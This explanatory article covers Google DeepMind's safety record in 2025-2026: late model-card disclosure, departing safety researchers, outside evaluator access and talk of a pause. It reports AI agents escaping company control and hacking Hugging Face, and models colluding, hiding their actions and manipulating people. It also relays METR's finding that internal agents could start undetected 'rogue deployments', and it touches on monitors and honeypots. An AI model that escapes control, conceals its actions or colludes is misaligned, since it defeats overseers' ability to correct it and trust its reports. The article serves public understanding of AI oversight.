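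On existential safety, the reviewers found that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy." That is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's explicit 2025 plan, which is more than 100 pages long. But the plan is a research agenda, so the criticism makes more sense if a strategy has to commit the company to something.

One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention." The objection applies to the probes in Gemini, which can flag an attack, but Google must act on the warning to stop it. A reviewer also argued that alignment is the wrong main strategy, because some of the worst harms so far, including suicides, arguably come from models that please their users too well. The team would probably call this a failure of alignment, since it treats flattery as something models learn from flawed rewards.

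### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Outsiders can judge only what Google publishes, and in 2025 it published an important safety document late. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers had promised to be open about how they assess their models' risks and whether outsiders take part. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests.

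Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when it made the model generally available. But within days of the launch, Google opened the model to users of the free Gemini app.

Google published a six-page model card on April 16, 22 days after the launch. Experts told TechCrunch that the card contained too little detail and didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework. Google published a fuller report on April 28.

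In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, in an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI UK. Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. But it said it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release.

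The dispute didn't show that Google had skipped any tests. But Google had promised openness as well as testing, and calling the release experimental is a weak defense, because people can misuse a model as soon as they can use it. Google has since published full safety reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. Its disclosure for Gemini 3.1 Pro had a smaller gap. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" after the final safety tests and hadn't mentioned them in the model card.

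### Two researchers go public

In September 2026, two former members of DeepMind's safety staff publicly explained why they were worried. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had announced his resignation and warned that AI could kill everyone.

Bilal Chughtai, who co-wrote the paper on why deception detectors are hard to test, left DeepMind in July, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). He wrote on X that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that there might not be much time left to prevent this.

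Chughtai argued that researchers know very little about how to train AI systems to reliably want what people want, and that capabilities are improving faster than alignment (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*). As an example of the danger, he cited reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped the company's control and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wanted companies to race less, accept more transparency and coordinate on a pace that society can safely absorb. He said his next job would be to help more people work effectively on catastrophic AI risk.

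Josh Engels worked on the probes for Gemini and led the study of DiffusionGemma's reasoning. He left DeepMind for METR, the nonprofit that tests AI systems, and announced the move three weeks later. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reports his warning that AI could cause "immense harm" in the next five years. He couldn't give a precise probability, but considered it high enough to make this the world's most pressing problem.

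Engels was most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He thought a safe version could bring enormous benefits, but that nobody yet knows how to make systems reliable enough to attempt it. As evidence, he pointed to reports of models colluding, hacking companies, hiding what they had done and manipulating people. Kanchwala writes that Engels thought these incidents showed that current models aren't aligned well enough to improve themselves safely, though he didn't consider the individual incidents especially dangerous.

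Engels said he liked his job at DeepMind and had declined offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He said he moved to METR because he thinks the stakes are so high. There, he plans to study how misalignment arises in training, whether existing protections are adequate, and whether the industry is on track to solve alignment.

Both men's reported warnings concern the whole industry. Alex Turner, who had left in June, objected specifically to Google's contract with the Pentagon. He said the contract lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. About 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the deal.

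### Leaving or staying

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In its hiring post, the DeepMind team argued instead, as Jan Leike had before the post, that safety researchers should work where AGI is likely to be built.

The team's recent work partly supports this argument. An outsider couldn't have put probes into Gemini or built honeypots around the code that Google's alignment researchers use. Shah and Farquhar also credit the team's work on the safety framework with Google's early start on protections. Neel Nanda's interpretability team has moved toward work that could help soon, partly because AGI might be only a few years away. Someone who expects AGI that soon has less time to influence a company from outside.

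Staff who stay may also help the company in ways they don't intend. Michael Nielsen has argued, about the field in general, that better alignment makes a model more useful and so more profitable. A respected safety team could also make a company look more careful than it is. And there is no publicly known case in which the team got Google to put safety advice ahead of an important launch.

Ajeya Cotra works with METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. She points out that scientists outside the AI companies would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain than employees from moving fast. If more of them were involved, she expects the industry would adopt safety standards with a very different balance between safety and speed. But she also says outsiders struggle to take part because companies know so much more than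 they do.

The choice depends largely on what Google would do if its safety researchers left. If it slowed down or lost credibility with governments, their departure might reduce the danger. If it kept building at the same pace, fewer people would be looking for Gemini's faults. Nobody has good evidence about which would happen. Engels's new job at METR is a compromise between the two positions, since METR is independent of the developers but needs their cooperation to study unreleased models.

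### What outside evaluators can see

Google has let outsiders examine its models in several ways, but its known arrangements give them less continuous access than Anthropic's and OpenAI's do.

Before releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google commissioned outside tests on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had switched off the runtime safeguards relevant to each tester's subject and hadn't logged the testers' questions or the model's answers. It pays testers and says the payments never depend on their conclusions. But Google publishes only its own summary of the results, so readers can't check whether it left out an awkward finding.

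METR had wider access in a pilot study in February and March 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and shared nonpublic information, such as how they used the models internally.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. That summary describes the companies together, so it doesn't show how Google compares with the others. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that Anthropic also let a METR researcher work inside the company for three weeks and look for ways a malicious Claude could start such a deployment unnoticed.

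Anthropic and OpenAI went further in the autumn. The table compares their arrangements with Google's.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can examine | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Google's commissioned tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro | The model before release, without some of its safeguards | Google writes the public summary. |
| METR's pilot study, which included Google | The most capable internal models, their chains of thought and some nonpublic information | METR published the report and said that, except where noted, no further redactions affected its conclusions. |
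| METR staff at Anthropic, October 2026 | Access similar to an employee's, for six people | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions. |
| Four embedded assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 | Access within an agreed scope | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays. |

Google has also worked on a narrower problem with outside evaluations. If evaluators send a company their test questions, the company could prepare its model for them in advance. But if the company hands over the model's weights instead, it risks losing intellectual property. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described "double-blind" evaluations, which run the test in a sealed part of Google's cloud. Cryptographic checks verify that the evaluator can't see the weights and Google can't see the questions.

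This could make test scores more trustworthy, but it doesn't let anyone examine how Google trains a model, what its agents do inside the company, or how often its monitors miss something. Embedded evaluators could add the most in those areas.

Independence is difficult even for METR, which acknowledges that companies it has worked with, including Google DeepMind, have given it access to their models and free use of them. A company could withdraw both after an unfavorable report. Cotra suggests that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. She also argues that companies' current safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or disprove, so evaluators need to produce new evidence as well as check those claims.

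### Who would slow down?

Chughtai's call for a slower pace has some support at the top of DeepMind. Legg has said that capabilities must not outrun safety. He thought Dario Amodei's proposal for slower releases deserved consideration but that people still needed to discuss how it would work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026), a Chinese report on Legg's interview with the Financial Times. James Manyika, another director of the DeepMind Institute, said that the only race Google wants to be in is the race to get AI right.

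Hassabis has said he would support a pause, but the Future of Life Institute notes that he and the leaders of other companies attach heavy conditions to it. Developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together on terms that everyone could verify. No company has promised to go first, and the proposals don't define what would start or end a pause.

This falls well short of a commitment by Google to slow down. The index's reviewers think Google has moved backward by effectively canceling the pause commitments in earlier versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. It is debatable how firm those commitments were, because the team told critics in 2024 that the framework contained none. Russell didn't single out Google, but he said in the Future of Life Institute's summary of the index that companies in the industry now plan to release systems "even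 if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so."

Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with their models. She considers such steps useful, but thinks lasting safety will probably require technical standards for every company. According to 凤凰网, Shah and Dragan similarly argue in their essay on readable reasoning that competition could weaken companies' incentive to keep models transparent, and that regulation could help.

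Google plans to set up a safety standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its main rivals, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. This could make it easier for the three to slow down together, since none would have to fall behind the other two. But they would be setting their own standards without government oversight, and developers outside the group could carry on as before.
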